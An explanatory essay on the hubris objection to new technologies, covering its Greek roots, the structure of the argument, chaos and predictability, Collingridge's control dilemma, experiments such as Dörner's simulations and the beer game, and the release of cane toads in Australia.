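# The Hubris Objection to New Technologies: Overestimating Our Power to Predict and Correct Complex Systems

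## What the hubris objection says

The hubris objection is an argument in the ethics of technology. It holds that people who introduce a powerful technology into a complex system, such as an ecosystem or the climate, overestimate how well they can predict its effects and correct what goes wrong, and that acting on this overestimate is a moral fault as well as a mistake. Critics have raised versions of it against nuclear energy, genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology and proposals to cool the planet by technical means. The charge is largely modern, though the word "hubris" is ancient.

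### From hybris to hubris

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines hybris as a kind of insult in which one person shames another purely for the pleasure of it. He says this pleasure comes from thinking oneself greatly superior to the victim, which is why he expects hybris of the young and the rich. Harm done in retaliation or for profit does not count. A scientist who releases an insect to save a harvest therefore does not commit hybris by Aristotle's definition, even if she has badly misjudged the insect.

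Classicists disagree about how far the Greek word *hybris* refers to an act and how far to the attitude behind it. On an older view, hybris was overconfidence that offended the gods. Fisher, in *Whose Honour?*, reports that scholars now generally agree on two elements: antisocial behaviour that affects the honour of the agent and of those affected by it, and a disposition of determined self-assertion that leads people to behave this way. Fisher gives the effect on others as much weight as the disposition. Cairns (1996), in *Hybris, Dishonour, and Thinking Big*, gives the disposition more weight, which brings the Greek word much closer to the English "hubris". He points to passages in which Aristotle describes people whose good fortune, real or imagined, has convinced them that nothing can go wrong, so that they feel neither fear nor pity. Cairns calls this a blind over-valuation of oneself.

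He also argues that hybris can occur without an intended victim. In one of his examples, a speech by Demosthenes about a lawsuit over money, Apollodorus will spend the disputed sums on his usual luxuries if he wins, while his opponent, Phormio, sinks into extreme need. Apollodorus dishonours Phormio by ignoring his claims entirely, without setting out to humiliate him, which is close to what critics of technology complain of.

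The modern sense of hubris keeps the inflated self-estimate and the disregard for other people but drops the pleasure in insulting them. In *Geoengineering and the Accusation of Hubris*, Meyer and Uhle (2015) give a definition that suits technology: people or groups show hubris if they "act with a reprehensible overestimation of their abilities". These abilities are technical (making the thing work) and epistemic (knowing what it will do). Hubristic agents think success is more likely than they have reason to believe. Their overestimation is reprehensible because it comes from arrogance rather than bad information, and because they disregard severe risks to others. Meyer and Uhle argue that people who took those others' interests seriously would rigorously examine the limits of their own abilities, which hubristic agents fail to do. Pleasure in their supposed control may be one reason for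 this failure, and it is nearly all that remains of the motive Aristotle described.

By this definition, hubris can succeed. An agent may reach her goal by luck, against every justified prediction, and still have misjudged her chances. A good outcome alone therefore doesn't disprove the charge of hubris, but repeated success can count as evidence against it. Suppose a developer puts her chance of success at 99 percent when the evidence supports only 60. One success is weak evidence that she was right, because both figures made it likely. Ten successes in ten independent attempts are much stronger evidence, because they would happen about nine times in ten if she was right and about six times in a thousand if the true figure was 60 percent. Her first attempt may still have been hubristic, but by the eleventh her confidence is justified. Meyer and Uhle say that in vitro fertilisation outlived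 the charge of "playing God" in much the same way.

### The argument, premise by premise

Meyer and Uhle's definition says when a person is hubristic. To get from there to an objection against introducing a technology, a critic has to supply several more steps:

1. The system that the technology enters is complex: its many parts interact, with feedback, thresholds or adaptation, so that effects need not be proportional to causes.
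2. The developers believe that they can predict the technology's effects, or correct the effects that they fail to predict, well enough to go ahead.
3. That belief exceeds the evidence for it.
4. The excess is culpable.
5. People other than the developers bear the risk.
6. Therefore there is a presumption against acting, that is, a reason that decides the matter unless someone shows stronger reasons on the other side.

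Scientists who study the system can test Premise 1. Experiments in which a small disturbance produces a large or distant change support it, as do earlier interventions that had side effects in places nobody was monitoring. A developer can refute it by showing that the technology affects a part of the system that interacts little with the rest, or that responses stay proportional to the disturbance over the range she cares about. Complexity also depends on the question. A river's ecology may be impossible to forecast even when an engineer can predict quite accurately how deep the water will be behind a dam.

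The second premise is about what particular people believe, so a critic needs evidence of those beliefs, such as published forecasts, the width of their error bars, and the size of the budget for monitoring and clean-up. The premise is false when developers admit that they do not know what will happen and act for some other reason. Meyer and Uhle concede that somebody might defend a drastic intervention out of desperation, believing the alternative is worse. Such a person may be wrong, even reckless, but has not overestimated our power to predict or correct the outcome.

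Premise 3 requires comparing the developers' confidence with their record, or with the record of others who attempted something similar. Because of the "or" in premise 2, a developer can claim to predict, to correct, or to do some of each. To show that her belief exceeds the evidence, the critic must therefore show both that prediction is poor and that correction would not make up for it.

Premise 4 is about blame, and it is the hardest premise to establish from outside. Ignored warnings, skipped tests and unexamined past failures are evidence of arrogance. A developer who sought out her critics, ran the available tests and published her uncertainties, but was still wrong, made an honest mistake. Meyer and Uhle cite Gareth Davies, who finds that people generally overestimate the benefits and underestimate the harm when exciting solutions appear. This tendency makes premise 3 more probable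 in any given case, but it seems to make premise 4 less probable, because it is odd to condemn one person for a weakness that everyone has. The critic's best reply is that people have a duty to guard against a known bias, and that neglecting this duty is a fault even if having the bias is not.

Premise 5 depends on who would suffer from a failure, whether they agreed to the risk, and whether they share in the gains. A test pilot who overrates her skill while flying alone over an empty sea is foolish, but the objection does not apply to her because she endangers only herself.

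The five premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because arrogant people sometimes do the right thing. The argument needs a further premise connecting the agent's fault to the wrongness of the act, and there are at least two candidates. One comes from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character traits it expresses. *Transcending Our Biology* (Kirkham, 2013) reports the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's formula that the right action is the one a truly virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. If a humble developer would hold back, then going ahead is wrong. But a humble developer might also go ahead with smaller steps and more monitoring, so we cannot apply the formula until we know what humility requires in the case at hand.

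The other candidate concerns evidence. If the developers have overestimated their abilities, their assurances become less credible, and anyone who relied on them has lost a reason to permit the project. This seems the stronger candidate for policy decisions. Critics may not welcome its implication that if an independent body checks the forecasts and finds them sound, that removes the presumption against the project, however arrogant the developers are.

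### What kind of objection it is

Philosophers divide objections to a technology into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic objection is to the practice itself, or the attitude it expresses, whatever the results. For example, someone might say that it is wrong to mix the genes of different species. Extrinsic objections are about likely consequences, such as the concern that these genes may spread to weeds.

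The hubris objection is hard to classify as either intrinsic or extrinsic. It condemns an attitude, and Meyer and Uhle say explicitly that hubris belongs to the agent, so strictly speaking no technology is hubristic. An agent can also be hubristic and succeed, because a good result does not cancel the fault. Yet whether the attitude is a fault depends on facts about the world. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that her bridge will stand very probably has good grounds for her confidence. The same confidence about what a new fish will do to a lake may be arrogance, because no one can predict a lake as reliably as a bridge. The objection is probably best classified as mixed. It is intrinsic in what it blames, but like extrinsic objections it depends on evidence, in this case evidence about predictability rather than about how things turn out.

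Because of this dependence on evidence, the objection differs from the claim that some boundary is sacred. If the developers had a perfect forecast and could reverse anything they did, someone who thinks that the genome or the sky is off limits would still object. The hubris objection would no longer apply, because nobody would be overestimating anything. "Playing God" can mean either charge. Meyer and Uhle take its secular point to be that people exceed the bounds of their competence, and on that reading it is the hubris objection. Kirkham similarly reads complaints about "vexing nature" as complaints about the agent's motives, including excessive pride, and denies that nature sets categorical limits that would end the discussion. That reading is generous, since some people who make such complaints surely do mean a categorical limit. Pride alone also does not establish premise 3, since a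 person may be unpleasantly proud of an ability that she really has.

A related idea is that hubris means denying that nature has value of its own. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston expressed a similar view. Meyer and Uhle set this idea aside for climate intervention, because respect for nature's value could favour intervening to prevent extinctions as easily as abstaining.

The objection also differs, though less sharply, from an ordinary estimate of risk. A risk analyst multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, while someone who raises the hubris objection questions whether to believe the person who supplied the probability. Suppose a developer's model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong in some important way and the true chance is 1 in 10. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006,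 six times the developer's figure. Most of it comes from the possibility that she does not understand the system.

A sceptic will say that a good analyst can do this calculation without mentioning vices, and that the word "hubris" adds only blame. This objection has some merit, but Meyer and Uhle answer that the concept has heuristic value because it helps people find underestimated risks. The places to look are those where a clever solution would spare its advocates an unwelcome change in their own behaviour and where others would suffer if it failed. The 5 percent in the example is itself a judgement, and advocates in that position are tempted to make it zero.

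### Why complex systems resist prediction

The objection depends largely on the claim that complexity limits foresight. A short calculation shows how strict this limit can be, even when the system has no randomness and the forecaster knows its rules perfectly.

The logistic map is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats the step with the result. Here x can represent an animal population as a share of the largest the habitat can hold. The population multiplies when it is sparse and crashes when it is crowded. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022.

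Now suppose that 0.3 was a measurement and the true value was 0.300001, an error of one millionth. After ten steps the forecast is 0.0434 and the true value is 0.0430, which is still close. After twenty steps the forecast is 0.942, which is near the population's ceiling, but the true value is 0.033, which means the population has almost vanished.

The reason is clear if we write x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle θ, and so doubles any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about 1.05 million, so an error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range. The error in x grows unevenly from step to step, but on average it doubles.

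Better instruments help surprisingly little. If the measurement is a thousand times more accurate, with an error of a billionth, the forecast at step twenty is right to within a thousandth. Ten steps later, that forecast has failed too: it predicts about 0.95, while the true value is about 0.34. The thousandfold improvement adds only ten steps because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Forecasting forty steps ahead instead of twenty would require measurements a million times more accurate.

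This toy model understates the difficulty in one respect, because forecasters of ecosystems and climates do not know the rule exactly and so have errors in the model as well as in the measurements. It overstates the difficulty in another, because a forecaster who loses track of the path still knows something. Over a long run of the logistic map, about a fifth of the values fall below 0.1 from almost any starting point, and a forecaster can rely on that without knowing when the low values will come. A developer may need only the averages, but whether they suffice depends on who gets hurt and how. Meyer and Uhle quote the United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC, on the unavoidable limits that chaos sets on prediction, and they argue that people need protection from floods and hurricanes in particular places.

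Averages also hold only as long as the rule stays the same, and introducing a powerful technology may well change the rule. If the 4 in the map is replaced by 3.5, the values stop wandering and settle into a repeating cycle of four numbers. Anyone who relied on the old statistics would then be wrong about nearly everything.

All of this concerns predictive control, which means steering a system by forecasting the effects of an action before taking it. Corrective control means measuring the result of an action, then adjusting or undoing it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. It has no weather forecast or model of the house, yet it still works when someone opens a window or guests arrive. Even the logistic map becomes manageable for someone who can take a fresh reading every ten steps, because this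 replaces one long forecast with many short ones, and most of the errors then stay around a thousandth.

So complexity does not by itself establish premise 3. But a thermostat depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because houses usually meet them. The sensor has to measure the right thing, the heating has to take effect before the pipes freeze, and the switch has to turn the heating off as well as on. A heater that responded a day late would leave the room alternately too hot and too cold, and with one that could not be switched off, the thermostat could detect overheating but not stop it. Similarly, people should be able to notice a technology's harm, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes permanent. The objection is most serious when they cannot do this and also cannot make useful forecasts far ahead.

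### Jonas and Collingridge

Two writers of the 1970s and 1980s gave the philosophy of technology its best-known statements of these difficulties. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) started from a contrast with older ethics. He argued that people in earlier ages had little foresight and little power, and were not to blame for either. The good and bad effects of an action were close to the act itself, nature as a whole seemed beyond injury, and no one held people responsible for the unintended later effects of a well-meant and well-considered act.

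In Jonas's account, modern technology breaks this arrangement. Its effects spread across the globe and far into the future, many of them are irreversible, and they accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation that the first agents never faced and for which past experience is no guide. People therefore have a duty to seek knowledge that matches the scale of their actions. Jonas argues that they cannot attain it, because the knowledge needed to predict falls behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power to act, so the duty to know must include recognising one's ignorance. He calls for a new kind of humility, prompted by the greatness of human power and not, as before, by its smallness, because people's power to act now exceeds their power to foresee, evaluate and judge.

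Jonas supports premise 4 in particular. If adequate foresight is out of reach, nobody can be at fault for lacking it, but people can be at fault for claiming to have it. He gives less support to premise 3, because he asserts the gap between power and foresight for modern technology in general, and some technologies are far easier to predict or withdraw than others. Taken literally, the remark that experience is powerless would also undermine the critic's use of past failures as evidence.

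David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma of timing in his 1980 book, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The consequences are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains, its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Control is harder later because other technologies, businesses and habits have come to depend on the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

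Predictive control is weakest early in a technology's development, when corrective control is easiest. By the time prediction has improved, correction has become difficult. A developer who says "we will fix any problems as they appear" may be overestimating their abilities by assuming that correction will stay as easy as it is in the early years. A critic can check this assumption by looking at how fast the technology is becoming indispensable.

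Collingridge did not conclude that people should refrain. He called correction "costly and slow", not impossible, and put most of his effort into remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected while citing the dilemma. He favoured corrigible decisions, which people can reverse at tolerable cost once they discover an error, and a continual search for errors. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, manage entrenchment before it sets in, and reduce the dogmatism of experts. He thought a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure. The first half of the dilemma is also less absolute than it looks, since knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes even when nobody yet knows much about the particular technology.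 His advice thus differs from the hubris objection's conclusion in step 6, which sets a presumption against acting, because he would have people ask first whether they could build the technology in a form that they can take back.

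## Experiments with people who manage simulated systems

The hubris objection depends on the claim that people who intervene in a complex system think they control it better than they do. Real interventions are a poor test of this claim, because nobody can run the same lake or economy twice. Since the mid-1970s, psychologists have instead put volunteers in charge of simulations, where every player faces the same system and the experimenter knows its rules.

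### Governing a region and a town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner (1983) remarks in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on his early experiments, that most people who write to newspapers about complicated political problems believe they could do much better if someone let them try. His experiments let people try by putting them in charge of simulated systems.

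One of Dörner's simulations was Tanaland, an invented African region whose inhabitants live by keeping cattle and sheep. More than 50 variables affected one another. Players acted as advisers who were supposed to improve living conditions. According to *Sim City* (2022), a blog post about Dörner's book *Die Logik des Misslingens* ("The Logic of Failure"), they could fertilise and irrigate fields, build dams, roads and power plants, and improve medical care. They had six planning sessions over ten simulated years, and at each one they could review the results and change or cancel earlier measures. Players could therefore correct course and did not have to rely on forecasts alone. Even so, almost none of them succeeded, according to *Solving Complex Problems*, a review of this research by the psychologist Joachim Funke.

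One player improved both the food supply and medical care. Births and life expectancy rose until the population outgrew the food supply and a famine followed. The food supply had grown by a steady amount, while the population had grown by a steady percentage. This difference is easy to miss. Suppose a region grows food for 1,000 people and adds enough for 50 more each year, while its population of 800 grows by 5 percent a year. The region starts with spare food for 200 people and still has enough for 197 after ten years, so an adviser who checks only the surplus will conclude that all is well, but the food runs short in year 18.

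Lohhausen was a simulated small German town with more than 2,000 variables. Each of 48 participants served as its mayor for ten simulated years, over eight two-hour sessions, with the vague instruction to look after the town's prosperity in the short and long term. They could change taxes, build houses and run the town-owned watch factory. The results were better than in Tanaland, whose fate Dörner calls "lamentable" in his book's chapter headings, where he calls Lohhausen's "not quite so lamentable". He says that some players did quite well and others worse. Even the good players did worse on some measures than the experimenters, who knew how the town worked.

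Dörner compared the best players with the worst. The worst behaved like a repair service, taking up whatever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it as soon as another looked more urgent. They spent less time reflecting on their own strategy and made isolated decisions, whereas the best players backed up each main measure with several supporting ones. As the game went on, the good players asked fewer but more detailed questions. Some of the poor players became aggressive when things went wrong. When production fell at a factory, for example, they accused the workers of sabotage and threatened to execute them.

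Neither intelligence tests nor prior knowledge predicted who would do well in the Lohhausen simulation, but Funke reports that self-confidence strongly did. This counts against the view that confidence itself is the problem. A mayor may need some self-confidence to keep thinking clearly during a crisis, and she can still be badly wrong about the effects of her next measure.

Delay caused trouble even in much smaller systems. In an experiment that Funke describes, 54 students had to control the temperature of a cold store by hand after being told that its automatic control had failed. Only about a fifth succeeded. The store responded late to each turn of the wheel, and many students kept changing the setting in response to the current reading before their last change had taken effect. In Berndt Brehmer's simulation of forest fires, the number of fire-fighting units hardly mattered as long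 as their total capacity stayed the same, but delayed feedback was disastrous. In Funke's own experiment with a small simulated ecosystem, delays also did harm, but having many connections between the variables seemed to do more.

### The beer game

The best-studied simulation with delays is the beer distribution game. Management students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been playing it for nearly three decades when Sterman (1987) analysed their results in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each ships beer to the next business down the line and orders more from the one above. Orders and goods both take time to arrive, so the retailer waits at least three or four weeks for beer, and longer if the wholesaler has run out. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered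 costs a dollar. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. This increase is the only outside disturbance in the game.

Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players. Their teams' costs averaged ten times his benchmark, which was the cost that a simple ordering rule achieves with well-chosen settings and the same limited information. He used this benchmark because the true minimum, which could only be lower, was too hard to calculate. The typical team first ran out of beer and then had far too much, in swings of about 21 weeks. The swings grew along the supply chain, and factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week although customers never bought more than eight.

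### How sensible orders produce a swing

A single shop can show the mechanism. Suppose a shopkeeper sells four cases a week and likes to have twelve in stock. She orders at the end of each week, and each order arrives three weeks later. Her customers then start buying eight cases a week, and she realises at once that the change is permanent. Each week she orders eight cases to replace what she sold, adding any shortfall if her stock is below twelve and subtracting any excess if it is above.

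The first two columns of figures show what happens if she ignores the beer already on its way, and the last two if she counts it. Stock means what she has left after the week's sales.

| Week | Stock, ignoring deliveries due | Order | Stock, counting deliveries due | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
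| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

In week 3 her shelves are empty, so she orders 20 cases, although 28 are already on the way. By week 7 she has 32 in stock and has stopped ordering, so she runs out again in week 12. If she carries on this way, her stock settles into an eleven-week cycle, ranging from a backlog of four cases to 40 cases in the storeroom. Each order looks reasonable given what is on her shelves.

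She can account for the beer on its way only if she knows how much there should be. When she orders, two earlier orders are still outstanding, and at the new rate of sales they should total 16 cases. She adds any shortfall to her order or subtracts any excess. One large order then corrects everything by week 4. Her sales forecast is perfect in both versions, so better forecasting would not have helped her.

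Sterman fitted a more general version of this rule to his players' decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order), but never less than zero.

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that she takes into account. The shopkeeper has α = 1 in both versions, with β = 0 in the first and β = 1 in the second. The rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in players' orders on average. The average β was only 0.34, and just five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. One factory manager with a β of zero raised his orders to 50 cases a week and later had 69 in stock. Another, who counted everything on order, smoothed out the wild orders he was getting from his distributor.

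After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what the customers had bought. Most drew a large wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week and then slumped. They blamed this imaginary wave for their losses, and some refused to believe the true figures. Although the players had failed at corrective control, many said that better forecasts of customer demand would have improved their results.

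The players overestimated how sound their own decisions were. This is not, strictly speaking, evidence that people overestimate their control, since many of the players said they felt helpless. But overestimating their decisions may be the more dangerous error, because a player who blames the customers has no reason to change how she orders.

### Experts and their margins of error

Psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean several things. In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimation (thinking you perform better than you do), overplacement (thinking you are better than other people), and overprecision (being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants). An ecologist who predicts that a new predator will reduce a pest by 50 to 55 percent is overprecise if the results of such releases range from 10 to 90 percent. She can be overprecise even if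 she has a low opinion of her own talents, or if the predator reduces the pest by more than she expected.

Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks but underestimate it on easy ones. Managing a complex system is difficult, so this finding supports the hubris objection. Overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, appears to be the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. This suggests examining the error bars on developers' predictions before their claims about their own abilities.

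Physicists' estimates of their own errors are a good test of overconfidence, because later measurements eventually show how wrong the earlier ones were. When physicists measure a constant such as the speed of light, they also report how far off they might be, and part of that figure is a judgement about faults in their method that repeated readings would not reveal. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined the historical record and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They compare this with the persistent overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory. When people in those experiments give a range they are 98 percent sure contains the right answer, it typically misses the answer 20 to 45 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

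This seems stronger evidence for premise 3, that developers' belief exceeds the evidence for it, than anything from Tanaland, because these were experts with good instruments, measuring quantities that do not react to being measured. It is weaker evidence that anyone is to blame, because people can be overprecise without being arrogant. However, other physicists could repeat the measurements and correct the errors, which may not be possible for the first release of an organism.

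Practical experience helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Funke describes an experiment by Franz Reither with twelve development workers who had six to eight years of experience in poor countries and twelve who were about to leave on their first mission. Working in groups of three, they managed Dagu, another simulated African region. The beginners tended to think in chains, from one cause to one effect, while the experienced workers thought more in networks of causes and allowed for side effects. But the experienced workers still failed to stabilise the population. They stood out most for reaching conclusions and continuing to act whatever the circumstances, which Funke calls "blind coping". Sterman's 44 players also included business executives, including senior managers at a large computer company, so inexperience alone cannot explain the results of the beer game.

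### Are the experiments fair?

One criticism of these experiments is that the simulations are artificial or too hard. The mayors of Lohhausen had eight sittings to understand more than 2,000 variables, and only a vague goal. Their failure is weak evidence about people who know what they want and have years to study their system. This criticism applies less to the beer game, which is simple enough to play on a board. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, made the game easier still by removing the usual operational causes of the swings in orders and telling all the players how likely each level of demand was. Orders still became more variable further up the supply chain.

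The measurements are also unreliable. Funke notes that when he wrote his review, nobody had repeated the Lohhausen study or many of the other simulation studies. In an experiment with a simulated nomad tribe, players' habits, such as how many questions they asked, were more stable from one attempt to the next than outcomes such as how many people starved. So it is risky to call someone a bad manager after a single game. The errors also don't look like fixed features of the human mind. *The Fate of the Moros* (1999) reports clear differences between the strategies of Indian and German students on the same kind of task.

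Players may also do badly because they have had no time to learn, and Funke's review gives this some support. Mathematics students who practised landing a simulated spacecraft on the moon came to understand how it responded, though their strategy remained far from the best possible. People who controlled a set of heated water tanks improved so much over twelve trials that the good ones could eventually set the valves in advance and make few corrections. But these systems were small and the experimenter reset them after each attempt, whereas a developer who releases something into a real ecosystem may get only one attempt.

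Training has produced mixed results. Funke describes a study in which 56 people worked for six hours on one simulation and then moved to another. Those who learned general management principles, and how to apply them, improved on 8 of 13 measures. Those without training improved on none and got worse on 5. Brief instruction about sixteen common errors also raised scores in simulations of a chocolate company and a wildfire. Training was less successful in the Lohhausen experiment. Some players learned about feedback and goal-setting, others learned a formal procedure for making decisions, and a control group had vague lessons in creative thinking. The first two groups said their training had helped moderately, but they performed no better than the control group. This is direct evidence that people can overestimate how much training has improved their ability, and it suggests that a developer's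 ability to talk fluently about systems is not a reason to trust her to manage one.

### Developers and laboratory players

Unlike most of these players, developers can build models, run field trials and ask colleagues to find their mistakes. Working with others doesn't remove the problem, since Reither's development workers played in groups, and Dörner and Güss included teams when they catalogued errors in three later simulations. But the beer game's ban on discussion surely made the game harder, and a real company would let people talk.

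Sterman thinks the difficulty for real managers is that they cannot see what competing firms have already ordered or begun to build, not that they forget their own orders. He points out that agricultural commodities and commercial construction, where investments take a long time to pay off and nobody knows everyone else's plans, are among the least stable markets. A careful developer could be in the same position if several others are introducing similar technologies into the same system, because she would know about her own unfinished experiments but not theirs. Sterman also warns that consultants and models have many of the same limitations as the managers who rely on them. If a model leaves out a delay, running it again will not correct the error.

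Developers also have a stake in the result. Sterman's players bet a dollar each, and they could admit that they had no idea what was happening without losing a project. A developer who gives an honest, wide range for the effects of her product may lose her funding to someone who gives a narrow one. Her tools should make her more accurate than a student in a laboratory, but her incentives may make her less candid, and we can't tell from the experiments which matters more in a given case.

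A regulator can get a better answer from her own record. If she has made 50 predictions with 90 percent ranges, about five of the true values should have fallen outside them. If 20 did, her next range is probably too narrow as well, and the regulator can widen it without judging her character. The beer game is a reason to ask her also how long each intervention takes to have its full effect, and which earlier interventions have not yet had theirs. If she cannot say, she is not ready to decide whether the system needs another intervention.

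## Cane toads and other animals released to control pests

Unlike players of Tanaland or the beer game, people who release an animal to control a pest usually cannot start again after a disaster. But they have done it thousands of times, so there is a long record of the results. Biologists call this practice biological control. In its classical form, they look for a natural enemy of an invasive pest in the pest's home region and release it where the pest is doing damage. The most notorious failure, the cane toad in Australia, departed from this pattern because the pest was a native beetle and the toad had never lived alongside it.

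### The release in Queensland

Sugar growers in Queensland had been losing cane since the 1880s to white grubs, the root-eating larvae of up to 13 native beetle species. By 1935, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, entomologists at Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations had studied the beetles for about 25 years and had tried insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and new ways of cultivating the cane. Some showed promise but were too expensive or hard to obtain, and the rest did not work.

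The evidence for the toad came from Puerto Rico, where Raquel Dexter presented a paper at a 1932 congress of sugar technologists on using toads against the beetles in the island's cane fields. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist from Hawaii, promptly shipped 154 toads home (Miller, 2012, *Toad Army Lands*), and Arthur Bell, an official of the Queensland Bureau, also came back with a favourable report. In June 1935 the Bureau's entomologist Reginald Mungomery helped collect 102 toads from the lawns of Honolulu. According to the Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*, 101 live toads reached Gordonvale, near Cairns, on 22 June and laid eggs in a fenced pond on 1 July, and Mungomery and a colleague released 2,400 toads on 19 August.

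Toads hunt on the ground, and in Puerto Rico they had a chance to eat the adult beetles every day, because the beetles fed in the trees at night and returned to the soil each morning. Queensland's grey-back beetle, the main target, spends about two weeks in the trees between leaving the soil and returning to lay its eggs. A 1935 newspaper article that Miller reproduces pointed out this difference and concluded that only further observation, once the toads were established in large numbers, could settle whether they would catch enough beetles, but by then it would be too late to remove them.

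PestSmart quotes the historian Peter Griggs, who found no evidence that the Bureau had tested whether the toads ate cane beetles. A short trial with a few caged toads and beetles might have shown whether they did. The Bureau also did not assess what else the toads might eat or which animals might die from eating them. It relied instead on enquiries in places where the toad already lived.

Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, publicly objected to releasing the cane toad. He wrote that it had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year round, and that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Fellow scientists called his fears "biologically impossible" and accused him of an incurable bias, according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*. The federal health department banned further releases in late 1935.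 Growers protested that they had already spent much time and money on the toads, Queensland's premier and agriculture minister took up their case, and Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban in 1936.

The Bureau clearly believed more than its evidence supported, and the growers' neighbours and the native wildlife bore much of the risk. It is harder to say whether the Bureau was also arrogant. The Conversation argues that the scientists were far from incompetent by the standards of their time. They had a published paper, international review, the endorsement of Australia's national science body and permission from the quarantine authorities, and releasing untested animals was common practice. But Griggs notes that the Bureau had tested its earlier remedies for the grubs cautiously and abandoned that caution for the toad. I think its failure to meet its own standard is a better reason to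 blame it than its failure to meet ours.

Miller suggests that an earlier success may also have made the sugar scientists too optimistic. From 1926 an Argentinian moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, had brought Australia's invasive prickly pear cactus under control. But past successes justify confidence only in similar attempts, and the toad was a different case because it eats almost anything it can swallow. The moth's caterpillars eat cactus, and Australia has no native cacti for them to harm.

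### What the toads did

In 1947 agriculture officials doubted a report that toads had reached Brisbane, because they thought southern Queensland was too dry for the animals to breed much. Toads have since spread south into New South Wales and, much faster, west through the Northern Territory into Western Australia. They occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, a study of how lizards respond to them.

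The toads did little to control the grey-back beetle. Bell himself said in 1947 that they had been little use against cane beetles, though he credited them with killing a different pest, the beetle borer. He also praised them for reducing snake numbers, since snakes died after eating them. Those deaths were an early sign of the toads' main harm, poisoning native predators. *Choosy cannibals*, a study of toad tadpoles, explains that the toad's poisons belong to a group of chemicals that no native Australian animal produces, so local predators were poorly adapted to them.

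Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species of giant monitor lizard at 45 sites. Toads had only recently reached some of the sites and had occupied others for up to 80 years. Numbers of the yellow-spotted monitor, which lives in the tropics, collapsed when toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites. Other surveys found that its numbers fell by more than 90 percent. The lace monitor of the east coast was largely unaffected in the long run, perhaps because it had more alternative prey. *Taking the bait*, a study of ways to protect freshwater crocodiles, reports large losses in some crocodile populations and hardly any in others. Froggatt correctly predicted that the toad would become a pest, but a forecast that it would poison every large predator would have been wrong.

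Corrective control depends on measurement, but nobody published a survey of the toad's effects on Australian wildlife until 1975, forty years after the release. When Mungomery wrote a history of the Bureau's research on cane insects in 1950, he left the toad out. The federal government first took some responsibility for the problem in 1986, when the toads had been breeding in the wild for half a century.

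Most efforts now aim to limit the damage rather than undo it. *Taking the bait* describes baits designed to help crocodiles and monitor lizards survive the toads' arrival. Other researchers study weaknesses in the toads, such as the tadpoles' habit of tracking newly hatched toads by their poison and eating them. Scientists have discussed using such habits against an invader far more often than they have done it. None of this work has cleared the toads from the areas they occupy.

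### Counting all the releases

The cane toad's release was one of thousands. The table compares insects introduced to control other insects with agents, also mostly insects, introduced to control weeds. The weed figures come from Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, with the last one recalculated as a share of all releases.

| | Against insect pests, to 2010 | Against weeds, to 2012 |
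|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 6,158 | 1,555 |
| Established | 33% | 63% |
| Removed most or all of the need for other control | 10% | 14% |

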